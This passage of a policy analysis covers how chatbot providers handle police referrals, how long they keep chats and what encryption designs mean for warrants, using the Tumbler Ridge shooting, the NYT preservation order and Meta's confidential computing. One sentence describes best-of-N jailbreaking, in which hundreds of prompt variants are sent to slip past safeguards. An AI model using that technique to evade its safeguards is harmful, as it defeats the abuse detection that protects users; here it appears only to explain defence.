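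OpenAI has not published the structured criteria, so an outsider cannot check whether staff applied them correctly. Other providers have disclosed less. Anthropic lists warnings, suspensions and terminations among its possible responses to a violation, but its transparency page gives no criteria for telling the police about a violent user and no count of such referrals. Google's general policy allows it to give an agency information if it reasonably believes that doing so can prevent death or serious physical harm. The policy does not explain how a Gemini conversation would come to anyone's attention. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, does not appear to have published a comparable step-by-step account.

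### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager from Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The user had described violent scenarios over several days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting. Human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the rules, and about a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian authorities. Management decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account.

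On February 10, 2026, the same person carried out a shooting at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School. Eight people died, five of them students. After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI found that the shooter had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. It then gave that account to the police.

Canadian ministers met OpenAI's leaders on February 24. Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for artificial intelligence, said afterwards that they were disappointed to hear of "no substantial new safety measures", according to Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). Two days later, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, sent Solomon a letter explaining the decision and promising changes.

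She wrote that OpenAI had not referred the account in June because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". The company had since made its criteria more flexible, so it could conclude that violence was a real possibility even if a user never mentioned a target, a method or a time. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the June account if it found the account today.

O'Leary also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks on the thresholds that trigger automated flags. OpenAI would direct users in distress to help in their own region.

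Her account suggests that the software found the conversations the first time and people read them, but the company didn't refer the case because it didn't meet the criteria. The basic test has changed less than the letter might suggest. Gizmodo had already described an OpenAI procedure in which reviewers could report an "imminent threat to others". The main difference is how much evidence of planning OpenAI expects to see. It is also easier to say that a user should have been referred after learning what that user did.

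O'Leary writes in the letter that OpenAI had begun revising its criteria "several months" earlier, but does not mention any review of accounts banned under the old criteria. A provider that changes its threshold should apply the new one to accounts it recently banned for violence, which are far fewer than its total user accounts. Nobody can know whether calling the police in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting eight months later.

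Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized to the town in April (Fortune, 2026). Families began suing in a California court that month, and the province filed its own case there on September 21. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026), an analysis of the court filings, counts the province's case as the 38th over the shooting in that court.

The province argues that OpenAI had a duty to warn the police. It relies on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California Supreme Court decision about a psychotherapist whose patient had threatened to kill a woman and later did. The court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. No court has applied the duty to an AI company. OpenAI doesn't know its users the way a therapist knows a patient, and the Tumbler Ridge user may not have named a victim. But the province alleges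 that OpenAI's reviewers had identified a credible risk and recommended telling the police. If that proves true, it would bring the case closer to *Tarasoff*.

The province also alleges that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats and then did so carelessly. If that claim succeeds, a provider that explains its referral procedure could face more liability than one that says nothing about it.

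*OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the shooter's second account to the police but refused to share the chat history with the province. In the lawsuits, a judge has since ordered the release of most of the logs.

### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no breakdown by country and no figure for an earlier quarter. Without an earlier figure, readers cannot tell whether the changes after Tumbler Ridge produced more referrals. OpenAI also did not disclose how many referrals led to an arrest.

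In those three months, OpenAI volunteered information about violent users more often than agencies had demanded content in the previous six months. The comparison is rough because a referral may contain less information than a response to a warrant.

OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to news reports of two cases, one about cyberstalking in Florida. The other concerns a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil who allegedly spent two months talking to ChatGPT about plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

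By these dates, the arrest was in June, before the quarter that OpenAI was counting. The referral may well have protected a child, but the case is not evidence of how accurate the 200 were. According to the lawyer, OpenAI gave investigators the man's prompts without ChatGPT's responses. If so, they could not see whether he had raised an idea himself or was answering a suggestion from the model. A referral should include both sides of the relevant exchange.

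The Brazilian police received the information through the FBI, and the suspect may have had no way to learn what OpenAI's reviewers had concluded or why. Direct contacts like the one OpenAI promised Canada would bypass the FBI, but the provider would then have to judge for itself how each country's police might use the information.

### False alarms among hundreds of millions of users

Very few users are planning an attack, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. The following calculation uses invented figures because no provider publishes its system's error rates.

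Suppose a hypothetical chatbot has 500 million users, and one in a million of them, or 500 people, are planning serious violence. The software flags 99% of the planners. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, which is a low error rate for a judgment about what a person intends. Staff then read every flagged conversation. Under a strict standard, they refer 90% of the flagged planners and 1% of the people wrongly flagged. Under a looser standard, those figures rise to 95% and 5%.

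| Group | Planning violence | Not planning violence | Share who are real threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 500 | About 500 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Flagged by the software | 495 | About 500,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Referred under the strict standard | 446 | About 5,000 | About 1 in 12 |
| Referred under the looser standard | 470 | About 25,000 | About 1 in 54 |

The software correctly clears 99.9% of harmless users, yet nearly everyone it flags is harmless. Human review helps a great deal, but about 11 of every 12 people referred under the strict standard would still be innocent. The looser standard would catch about 25 more planners, but it would also refer roughly 20,000 more people to the police who were not planning anything, or about 800 for each additional planner.

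Real systems could do worse than the example, because a dark short story that the software wrongly flags may also mislead the reviewer, or better, if staff have more context than the example assumes. Some of the innocent people would be in serious distress and might benefit from help, though not necessarily from the police.

OpenAI's roughly 200 referrals are far fewer than even the strict standard would produce here. Such a small total limits how many innocent people are involved, but it may also mean that OpenAI misses some real threats. To judge the balance, outsiders would need to know how many flags staff reviewed, how many referrals the police considered well founded, and how many violent users OpenAI had seen but not referred.

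Anthropic's appeals figures are rare evidence of how often a provider reverses its own decisions. In the first half of 2026, it banned 11.4 million accounts and received 398,000 appeals. It granted 42,000 of them, or about one in ten, and reversed those bans. The bans cover every kind of violation, and people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal, so this share doesn't measure how often the company misjudges threats. A user whom a provider wrongly refers to the police has no comparable appeals process.

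### How low the threshold should be

The police can check things that a provider cannot, such as whether a user has a criminal record, owns guns or has had the police called to their home before. This is a good reason for a provider to refer a case before it is certain. If it waits until it knows the target, method and date, its reviewers must establish the facts they are least able to see. The flexibility that OpenAI added after June 2025 therefore seems sensible.

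A police visit can do harm even if the officers find nothing. It can frighten someone who confided in a chatbot because they had nobody else to talk to, and armed officers sometimes make a mental health crisis worse. The user's name may also stay in police files. A judge considers the evidence before issuing a warrant, but a company refers users to the police under its own unpublished criteria, and the user may never learn of the referral.

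Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, opposes making such reports compulsory. Geist (2026) argues that companies would have to analyze prompts and patterns in private conversations to find dangerous users, which would bring monitoring into spaces that earlier Canadian proposals had deliberately left alone. This objection is weaker for OpenAI and Anthropic, which already monitor conversations, than for a provider that does not scan chats or has encrypted them so that it cannot read them.

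The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a research center at McGill University, is more concerned that companies set the thresholds in secret. It calls decisions about when to involve the police and how to handle referrals across borders "entirely internal and opaque". Both criticisms are compatible with a provider making some referrals, but they suggest that the rules should be public.

Liability currently pushes providers toward reporting too much. OpenAI faces dozens of lawsuits for failing to report one user, while someone it wrongly reports may never learn enough to sue. A company that set its reporting threshold mainly to avoid lawsuits would probably set it too low.

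The SCA may also limit how far a covered provider can lower its threshold for reporting users. A vague worry about a user's state of mind would not satisfy the emergency exception. A company that built software to look for evidence of crimes would have difficulty invoking the exception for evidence found inadvertently. A provider could argue that users consented through its terms of service, but a court might not read general terms so broadly. If the SCA does not cover chatbots, none of these limits applies.

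A provider should set a lower threshold for sending a case to an expert than for reporting it to the police. A mistaken review by a psychologist wastes some money and intrudes somewhat on the user's privacy, whereas a mistaken referral can bring officers to someone's door. The provider should record who made each decision and why, have an outside auditor examine a sample that includes cases it did not refer, and tell the user afterwards unless this would endanger someone.

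### When a company's search becomes a government search

A provider that scans its own servers for its own reasons does not violate the Fourth Amendment. The Supreme Court considered what the police may do after a private search in *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984). FedEx employees had opened a damaged package and found white powder, and federal agents then examined it without a warrant. The Court held that the agents could look again at what the employees had already seen. The police generally need a warrant to go further than the private search did.

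Courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that software has flagged but no company employee has viewed. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's system had matched four email attachments to known abuse images, but nobody at Google had opened those files. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that an officer who opened them without a warrant had conducted a search. The Sixth Circuit had reached the opposite result in *United States v. Miller* (2020), reasoning that a hash match made it virtually certain what the officer would see.

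A threat classifier's score offers no such certainty, so human review makes a referral easier to defend in court as well as protecting the user. If OpenAI's staff have read a conversation, the police can argue that they are only repeating a private search. If staff read only one chat but the company sends the user's entire history, that argument fails for the other chats. Providers should therefore send only the messages a person has reviewed and record which ones those were.

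A private search can also count as a government search from the start if the company acts as the government's agent. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests that private railroads carried out under federal rules. Some of the rules authorized tests without requiring them, but the Court still found enough government involvement because officials had encouraged the testing, removed legal obstacles to it and wanted access to the results.

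This helps explain why section 2258A requires providers to report abuse material but not to search for it. Courts have generally treated providers' scanning as private because the companies have their own reasons to keep such material off their services. If a law ordered chatbot companies to scan for threats and pass them to the police, it would be much harder to argue that the scanning was private. Defendants might then succeed in excluding the evidence, which could make some violent people harder to convict. Emergency requests are different because the agency starts the search, so the government would usually rely on the emergency itself to excuse the lack of a warrant.

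### What Canada's Bill C-34 would require

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The bill would not require chatbot companies to report users to the police. Geist (2026), in *Everything All At Once*, notes that the government resisted pressure to require this and chose to require disclosure instead.

The bill would require each company it covers to publish a digital safety plan. The plan would include the criteria "if any" that the company uses to decide whether to notify the police of a risk of death or serious injury, and the number and circumstances of its notifications. The words "if any" mean that a company could lawfully have no criteria, but it would have to say so publicly. The figures would be somewhat more detailed than OpenAI's bare total of 200.

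The bill would also require a chatbot to interrupt a conversation immediately if the user expressed an intention to commit suicide, self-harm or seriously hurt someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available. According to *Bill C-34 at a glance*, a summary by the law firm Osler, companies would have no general duty to search for harmful content, although regulations could require them to block uploads of abuse material. But a chatbot can interrupt a dangerous conversation only if software has recognized it, so in practice the bill would require a form of automated monitoring, though it would not require anyone to tell the police.

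A new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, could issue guidance on when companies should contact law enforcement, according to the legal network GALA. It could also impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. An opinion article in the Epoch Times argues that unclear duties and penalties of this size would lead companies to report more users to the police. The effect would be indirect, since companies would have no duty to report. But the concern is plausible, because a company that published a very low number of notifications might look negligent after the next attack. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists the right against unreasonable search and seizure among the constitutional rights the bill affects.

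The government could return to compulsory reporting later, since the bill provides for a review that would recommend whether to impose a duty to notify the police. Geist describes this as a five-year review, while DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) says the whole law would be reviewed within three years of taking effect and every five years after that.

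Bill C-34 is not yet law. On December 5, 2026, the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and expected to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass. It has also left many details, including which chatbots the law would cover, to regulations that nobody has written. Geist reads the bill's definition as covering ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, since it includes any system "capable" of simulating a sustained human relationship. DLA Piper expects that bringing every provision into force could take years.

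## Deciding how long to keep conversations

A company can't hand over a conversation it has erased, whether the demand is a warrant, a production order from Paris or an emergency request. Pfefferkorn says of user data that "if you keep it, they will come," meaning that a company that stores data in a form it can read will eventually get a government request for some of it.

A provider should set its deletion schedule before any demand arrives. Routine deletion is generally lawful, but deleting a chat because the police have requested a copy could be obstruction of justice.

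### What five companies keep

The retention periods below apply to consumer accounts. They come mainly from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's retention page, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service*, which cover Grok now that xAI has become SpaceXSI. An older xAI FAQ (2025) adds some details. Meta's instructions for deleting Meta AI chats give no retention period, so two of the Meta entries rely on the company's general terms and privacy policy, as quoted by the policy tracker ConductAtlas.

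| Provider | Ordinary chats | Deleted chats | Temporary chats | Chats used for training | Chats flagged for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | No period given; de-identified copies can outlast deletion | No period given; can exceed 30 days |
| Anthropic | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days | No separate period given | Up to 5 years, de-identified | Up to 2 years; classifier scores up to 7 |
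| Google | 18 months by default; users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | No period given in the Gemini notice | 72 hours | Up to 3 years if a person has reviewed the chat | No fixed period; longer if needed for security or abuse prevention |
| Meta | As long as Meta needs them | Up to 90 days | Not saved in Incognito Chat | No period given | No period given |
| xAI (SpaceXSI) | As long as the user wishes | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | No period given; de-identified copies can outlast deletion | No period given; can exceed 30 days |

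Google is the only one of the five that sets ordinary chats to expire by default, after 18 months. An agency could request three years of conversations from the account of someone who has used ChatGPT that long and never cleared the history, but only the last 18 months if that person had used Gemini with the default settings.

Google's deletion promise doesn't cover Gemini chats that a human reviewer has looked at, which Google keeps for up to three years even if the user deletes them. Google disconnects these chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. This makes it harder to find a named person's chats, though the text may still reveal who wrote it.

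The retention periods for flagged chats matter most to police, who are more likely to want a conversation about a threat than an ordinary one. Only Anthropic gives a specific period for these chats. OpenAI and xAI reserve the right to keep chats longer for security reasons without saying how long, so their users cannot know when a flagged chat has been deleted. Both companies should publish a maximum retention period.

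Deleting a ChatGPT conversation does not delete files the user saved separately to the app's Library. A person who deletes a chat about a blood test may still have the test results in their account.

### Preservation requests

An agency that does not yet have a warrant can require a covered provider to keep existing records by sending a preservation request under 18 U.S.C. § 2703(f). The request lasts 90 days and can be renewed once for another 90. The agency doesn't need a judge's approval or any particular level of suspicion, but it gets no data until it serves legal process.

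The request does not cover conversations that the user has later. An agency that wants those preserved has to send another request.

Suppose a ChatGPT user has an incriminating conversation on March 1, 2026. Police send OpenAI a preservation request on April 10 and a warrant on June 20. Whether they get the chat depends on when the user deleted it.

| User deletes the chat on | What OpenAI has on April 10 | What the June 20 warrant produces |
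|---|---|---|
| March 5 | Nothing, because the 30 days ended on April 4 | Nothing |
| March 25 | Perhaps a copy, which OpenAI has until April 24 to erase | The chat, if OpenAI still had it on April 10 |
| April 12 | The whole chat | The chat, although the user can no longer see it |

Without the preservation request, OpenAI would by May 12 have erased the chat deleted on April 12, and the warrant would have come too late. The request gives the police until July 9 to return with a warrant, or until October 7 if they renew the request. The example assumes that OpenAI's safety systems did not flag the chat. If they did, even the chat deleted on March 5 might survive.

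Because OpenAI doesn't promise to tell users about these requests, the user who deleted the chat on April 12 may believe for months that it no longer exists. A provider should record when each preservation period ends and erase the copy then, unless it has another reason to keep it. Otherwise, it could end up keeping the chat permanently because of a request that no judge reviewed.

Anthropic received seven preservation requests covering 29 accounts in the second half of 2025, but only two demands for content, covering eight accounts. Some agencies may have requested preservation but never demanded the chats. Others may have demanded them after December or wanted only account details.

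### The New York Times case

The best-known test of a chatbot company's deletion promises came from a civil lawsuit, not a police investigation. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for training its models on their articles without permission. In 2025 they asked the court to order OpenAI to keep its users' chats, which might contain evidence for their case.

The resulting order required OpenAI to keep consumer ChatGPT and API content indefinitely, including chats it would normally have erased within 30 days. OpenAI confirmed it had been preserving deleted and temporary chats since mid-May, according to VentureBeat. One user's complaint that "my deleted chatgpt chats are actually not deleted" drew more than a million views on X.

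The order did not cover Enterprise and Edu accounts or API customers with zero data retention. A court could have included Enterprise accounts, but it could not have ordered OpenAI to preserve text from those API customers, because the company had never stored it.

OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on September 26, 2025, according to its *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). In October, the company was still storing some data from April to September because the Times continued to demand it. OpenAI no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The April start date probably reflects the 30-day deletion period, since a chat that a user deleted in late April could still have been on OpenAI's servers when the order arrived. If a user deleted a chat in June 2025, OpenAI may still have had a copy that autumn.

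The later dispute over 20 million logs concerned different data. The publishers first sought 120 million logs, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million with personal details removed, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI then opposed an order to hand over the whole sample. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the conversations dated from December 2022 to November 2024, so they ended about six months before the preservation order. The National Law Review notes that the dispute was possible because OpenAI had stored tens of billions of logs.

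OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it complied with the order after Judge Stein upheld it in January 2026. In March, Magistrate Judge Wang ordered the company to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

In October, OpenAI argued that its expert had found only 24 verbatim copies of the publishers' text in the 20 million chats, or about one for every 830,000 chats (PayAuthors, *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion*, 2026). The figure comes from one side's expert, but if it is right, the publishers received hundreds of thousands of irrelevant conversations for each useful one. The parties were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling in early November (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York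 Times*, 2026).

Deleting logs carries a legal risk too. In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of deleting ChatGPT logs and concealing search tools, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. A provider facing a lawsuit must stop deleting data that may be relevant, so its lawyers should define that data as narrowly as they can justify.

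The preservation order mattered to police because it kept conversations that would otherwise have been deleted and unavailable even with a warrant. It gave police no right to the chats, and no police force was a party to the case. OpenAI allowed only a small legal and security team to access the preserved data, and only for "meeting legal obligations", which seems broad enough to include complying with a valid warrant. OpenAI has not said whether it searched this data in response to a police demand, and no public case shows that it did.

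### How Google gave up its location database

Google reduced what it could disclose by changing where it stored data. After years of geofence warrants, the company announced in December 2023 that it would move users' location history from its servers to their phones. Users could still back up the data, but Google would encrypt the backups so that it could not read them. Pfefferkorn attributes the change to the volume of reverse warrants, although it also served users who didn't want Google to have a record of their movements.

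Once the histories are on separate phones, Google has no central database to search in response to a geofence warrant. Police can still get a warrant for a particular suspect's phone, so the redesign ended mass searches of this data but not targeted ones, which is a good result for privacy. But it also makes investigations with no suspect harder, like that of the credit union robbery in *Chatrie*, where location data gave police their lead.

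Google has not done the same with Gemini, whose chats it stores on its servers by default.

### What an equivalent would cost a chatbot

A chatbot company could copy Google's design by keeping chat history on the user's phone. The app would send the relevant part with each new message, and the company's servers would compute the reply and then discard the text. Police could no longer obtain old chats from the company or search every user's history for a phrase. They might still seek an order to record a suspect's future messages, since the company would briefly have each one in readable form.

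Meta announced Incognito Chat in May 2026. In *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI*, the company promises that it doesn't save these conversations and cannot read them while its servers process them. The feature has noticeable limits. At launch, users could not upload images, according to MacRumors (2026), and by default the messages disappear for the user as well.

Memory is probably the easiest feature to preserve. A user's phone could store the notes that a chatbot uses in later conversations, and an encrypted backup could carry them to a laptop. This would be somewhat less convenient for users, particularly if they lost a phone without a backup.

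**Training** would be affected more, because the company could no longer collect chats by default. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI already let users keep their chats out of training, so a provider could ask willing users to contribute conversations instead. The loss would be mainly commercial, which is a weak reason to store the chats of someone who has opted out.

**Abuse detection** is a stronger reason to keep data. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required by default that data from its most capable models be kept for 30 days, even for business customers that had zero data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. A system that examines each request separately may miss the pattern. Anthropic's staff cannot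 read the retained text by default, and the company logs each time a reviewer opens it.

OpenAI took a different approach in August with Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across interactions while the customer keeps the text or holds the encryption keys. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a suspected problem. Anthropic has since moved in a similar direction. According to its *Covered Models*, Anthropic offers eligible customers temporary zero data retention, and a system that can keep the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud is due to roll out in phases from fall 2026.

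Both companies' plans suggest that monitoring over time requires someone to keep the text, but not necessarily the provider. Neither has published figures showing how much misuse its system catches or misses. The approach works better for businesses than for consumers. A bank can store its employees' prompts and investigate an alert, but a consumer planning a crime could erase the evidence from their own phone.

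Stored chats can help users too. MacRumors points out that families suing OpenAI over deaths have relied on conversations they recovered. They would have far less evidence without them. Keeping chat history on a phone would serve these families better than deleting it everywhere.

Legal duties justify keeping some data, but much less than most providers store. A provider must comply with preservation requests and litigation holds, and section 2258A requires it to preserve the contents of a child-safety report for a year. American law does not generally require a company to keep everyone's chats in case an agency asks for them.

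These duties also limit how much a company can promise to delete. In a July 2026 test, the coding tool Grok Build uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). Elon Musk responded that all user data uploaded until then would be "completely and utterly deleted". The company could not lawfully have kept that promise in full if an agency had already sent a preservation request for one of those accounts, a conflict it would have avoided by not collecting the files.

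A full equivalent of Google's redesign would probably make misuse of a consumer chatbot too hard to detect, at least until someone shows that monitoring works without central storage. Shorter retention would interfere with detection far less. OpenAI and Anthropic could make ordinary chats expire by default, as Google does, and let users opt in to a permanent archive. OpenAI could also cut its limit for temporary chats from 30 days to Google's 72 hours, which would give an agency three days to send a preservation request before an unflagged chat was deleted.

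## Choosing encryption, and what it does to safety monitoring

A provider that keeps conversations can still limit what it can hand over by encrypting them with keys it does not have. A warrant would then produce only scrambled text. Messaging companies have done this for years, but a chatbot has to read a message to answer it.

### Why a chatbot is not a messenger

When two people write to each other on WhatsApp or Signal, the sender's phone encrypts each message and the recipient's phone decrypts it. With this end-to-end encryption, the company relays messages it cannot read. A chatbot user writes to a model that is usually too large to run on a phone, so the text has to be decrypted on a server that the provider runs. Because that server is one of the two endpoints, a provider could truthfully describe the link between phone and server as end-to-end encrypted and still be able to read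 the messages.

Christakis and Swire (2026) point out in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* that this also changes what a government is asking for. A messaging company relays a conversation between other people, whereas a chatbot's provider operates one side of the conversation.

Ideally, the model would work on text that stayed encrypted throughout. But current privacy techniques either make the answers worse or run several orders of magnitude slower, according to *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025). In practice, a provider chooses where the text becomes readable and who holds the keys.

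### What a warrant would produce under four designs

| Design | Where the text is readable | What a warrant to the provider could produce |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption in transit and at rest, with provider-held keys | The provider's servers, at any time | All stored content and non-content data |
| Stored history encrypted with user-held keys | The provider's servers, while the model answers | Non-content data, scrambled history and any readable copies kept for safety |
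| Confidential computing | Isolated memory on a server, while the model answers | Non-content data, but no readable content if the design works and the provider stores none |
| Model on the user's device | The user's device | No chats; perhaps account or download records |

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok ordinarily use the first design, so the company can decrypt a stored chat whenever it receives a valid warrant.

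Lumo, a chatbot from the Swiss company Proton, uses the second design for its saved chats, but Proton's servers still handle each prompt in readable form while the model answers. An agency could not get readable copies of last month's conversations, but it might seek an order to capture future ones. In the United States, such an order would probably have to meet the stricter rules for wiretaps. If a provider also scans messages as they arrive and saves readable copies of the ones it flags, police with a warrant could still get the chats they are most likely to want.

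None of the four designs protects chat history that remains on an unlocked phone, which is where police found Ryan Schaefer's chats. Messages in Meta's Incognito Chat disappear by default, but a record can remain on the phone if the user turns on WhatsApp's transparency reports, which are normally off. These reports list what the app sent for processing, often including the messages and replies, and the user chooses where on the device to save them.

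### Confidential computing, step by step

Confidential computing processes data in hardware-isolated memory, often called an enclave, that the server's operator is meant to be unable to read. Incognito Chat uses such a system. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes how a request passes through it.

1. **Isolated memory.** The model runs in an enclave on AMD processors and Nvidia graphics chips. The AMD processor encrypts the enclave's main memory, so the server's own operating system and Meta's administrators should see only scrambled data.
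2. **Anonymous routing.** The app gets a token that proves it is a genuine copy of WhatsApp without identifying the user. It then connects through a relay run by another company, Fastly, which sees the user's IP address but cannot read the request.
3. **Remote attestation.** Before it sends any text, the app requires proof of what the server is running. The processor computes a digital fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key unique to that chip. The app checks the signature, and a fresh random number prevents the server from reusing an old proof.
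4. **Published code.** The app also checks that the software's fingerprint has an entry in a log kept by Cloudflare. Meta has committed to releasing the programs behind those entries to eligible researchers, so that they can look for a hidden way out for the data.
5. **Key exchange.** The signed proof includes a new public key that the enclave has just created. The app uses it to agree on a session key that only the user's device and the enclave hold.
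6. **No stored conversation.** The enclave decrypts the message, produces an answer, encrypts it and discards the text. It has no database, so the app sends the earlier part of the conversation again with every new message. Staff cannot log in to the enclave, and only log entries of approved types can leave it.

A compliance team that received a warrant for an Incognito Chat could therefore produce account details and perhaps evidence that the person used the feature, but no transcript. It should avoid telling the agency it has nothing. On some routes, the user's device connects directly to Meta after the first step, which can reveal the IP address. An agency could also ask Fastly for connection records, if Fastly keeps them.

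Apple introduced a similar system in 2024 for the AI features on its devices. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* requires that not even Apple's staff can see a user's data during processing, and that no log retains it afterwards. In 2026 Apple began extending the system to Google's data centers, using Nvidia chips, but *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the full protections would arrive gradually over a summer preview.

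Google's version supports features on Pixel phones. Google's *Private AI Compute* cites Magic Cue, which offers suggestions, and the Recorder app, which summarizes transcripts. Someone who opens Gemini to ask about a rash is using a different service.

Confer, a chatbot from Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike, was built around this kind of privacy from the start. Goodin (2026) reports in *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did* that the service runs on open-source software that users can verify and is designed to keep conversations unreadable to its operator and to police. Marlinspike has since announced that he will integrate Confer's technology into Meta AI while Confer stays independent, according to Muffett in *Moxie Marlinspike, of Signal fame, announces partnership with Meta*.

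Speed is not a good reason for other providers to hold back. Biderman and colleagues ran models in an enclave on an Nvidia H100 chip and found that the added delay was negligible for large enough models, such as one with 32 billion parameters.

### Where the protection can fail

Attackers with physical access to a server are the hardest to stop. Christakis and Swire cite TEE.fail, an attack in which researchers placed equipment on the connection between a server's processor and its memory. Meta's threat model also includes attacks that make a compromised machine look legitimate to the app. Both matter because the company that runs the data center has the easiest access to the hardware, and users are not supposed to have to trust that company.

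Providers can make such attacks harder. Meta logs the identities of the machines it authorizes and routes a user's first connection without knowing who the user is, so that an insider cannot easily send one person's chats to a doctored server. Apple keeps a permanent ledger of every Google machine in its system and, for the parts that could leak user data, also requires proof from at least two independent hardware vendors. A successful attacker would generally get only conversations in progress, because an enclave that works as intended has already erased the old ones.

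Meta discloses several remaining gaps:

- AMD does not count some side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from patterns such as memory use, as flaws that its protection must prevent.
- The memory on the Nvidia chips is unencrypted, and so are some connections between chips when a model needs several of them.
- The design assumes that the hardware vendors are not helping an attacker.
- Meta keeps its models and system prompts private, so researchers cannot inspect everything that shapes an answer.

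Web search can also leak information. If a question needs recent information, the model can send up to five search queries of up to 100 characters each, in readable form, to Meta's servers and then to a search company. Meta does not attach the user's identity to the queries, but one about a rare illness in a small town may still identify the user. Users can turn web search off.

Audits have found serious errors in these systems. The security firm Trail of Bits found 28 issues in Meta's system, eight of them severe, and Christakis and Swire report that Meta fixed all eight before release. NCC Group found that under certain conditions the timing of traffic through Google's relay could reveal users' identities, according to The Hacker News (2025). Google considered the risk low because so many people use the system at once. NCC Group (2025) also noted that it could not fully examine several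 components, including the relay. An audit covers one version of a system, so a provider should repeat it after major changes.

Attestation can also prove less than users assume. In *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, Bednar examined the service Venice and found that its proof did not cover the model or the software serving it, and could not show whether someone had added a key that lets an administrator log in. Bednar still considers the proof substantially better evidence than an ordinary promise. Buyers comparing services can ask which programs the proof covers and who can inspect them.

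The user's app is another weak point because it performs the checks and the provider writes it. A company could in theory ship an update that skips the checks, so independent inspection of the app is as important as inspection of the server.

### What OpenAI has promised and released

In August 2025, Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI was "very serious" about adding encryption to ChatGPT, probably starting with temporary chats, but had no timeline, according to Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025). That November, during the dispute over 20 million logs, OpenAI put "client-side encryption" on its long-term roadmap and wrote that such features would prevent even the company from accessing conversations.

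Client-side encryption means the user's device encrypts the text before sending it. OpenAI's phrase could describe either a stored history with user-held keys or confidential computing, and police would get very different amounts of data from the two.

In the same statement, OpenAI promised automated systems to detect safety problems. Privacy Guides' *OpenAI Announces Plans for "Client-Side Encryption" for ChatGPT* (2025) quotes OpenAI's plan to let a small, vetted team see only the most serious cases, such as threats to someone's life. The system would have to decrypt those chats for the team to review them, and OpenAI would then hold readable copies that the government could obtain with a warrant.

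As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have released client-side encryption for consumer chats. On October 20 it introduced locked chats for Enterprise and Edu customers, which open with a four-digit PIN or the device's authentication. OpenAI says locked chats stay in the message logs available through its Compliance Platform. The lock hides a chat from someone who picks up the user's laptop, but not from an employer or an agency with a warrant. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing goes further than the lock, but only for business customers.

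Anthropic has published a paper on what confidential computing would require for a model like Claude. The company's ordinary consumer service still receives chats in readable form.

### What happens to safety monitoring

OpenAI's referral procedure starts with software scanning chats and ends with people reading them. The table shows how much of this work would still be possible under each design.

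| Design | Abuse detection | Referrals | Child-safety reports | Misuse investigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
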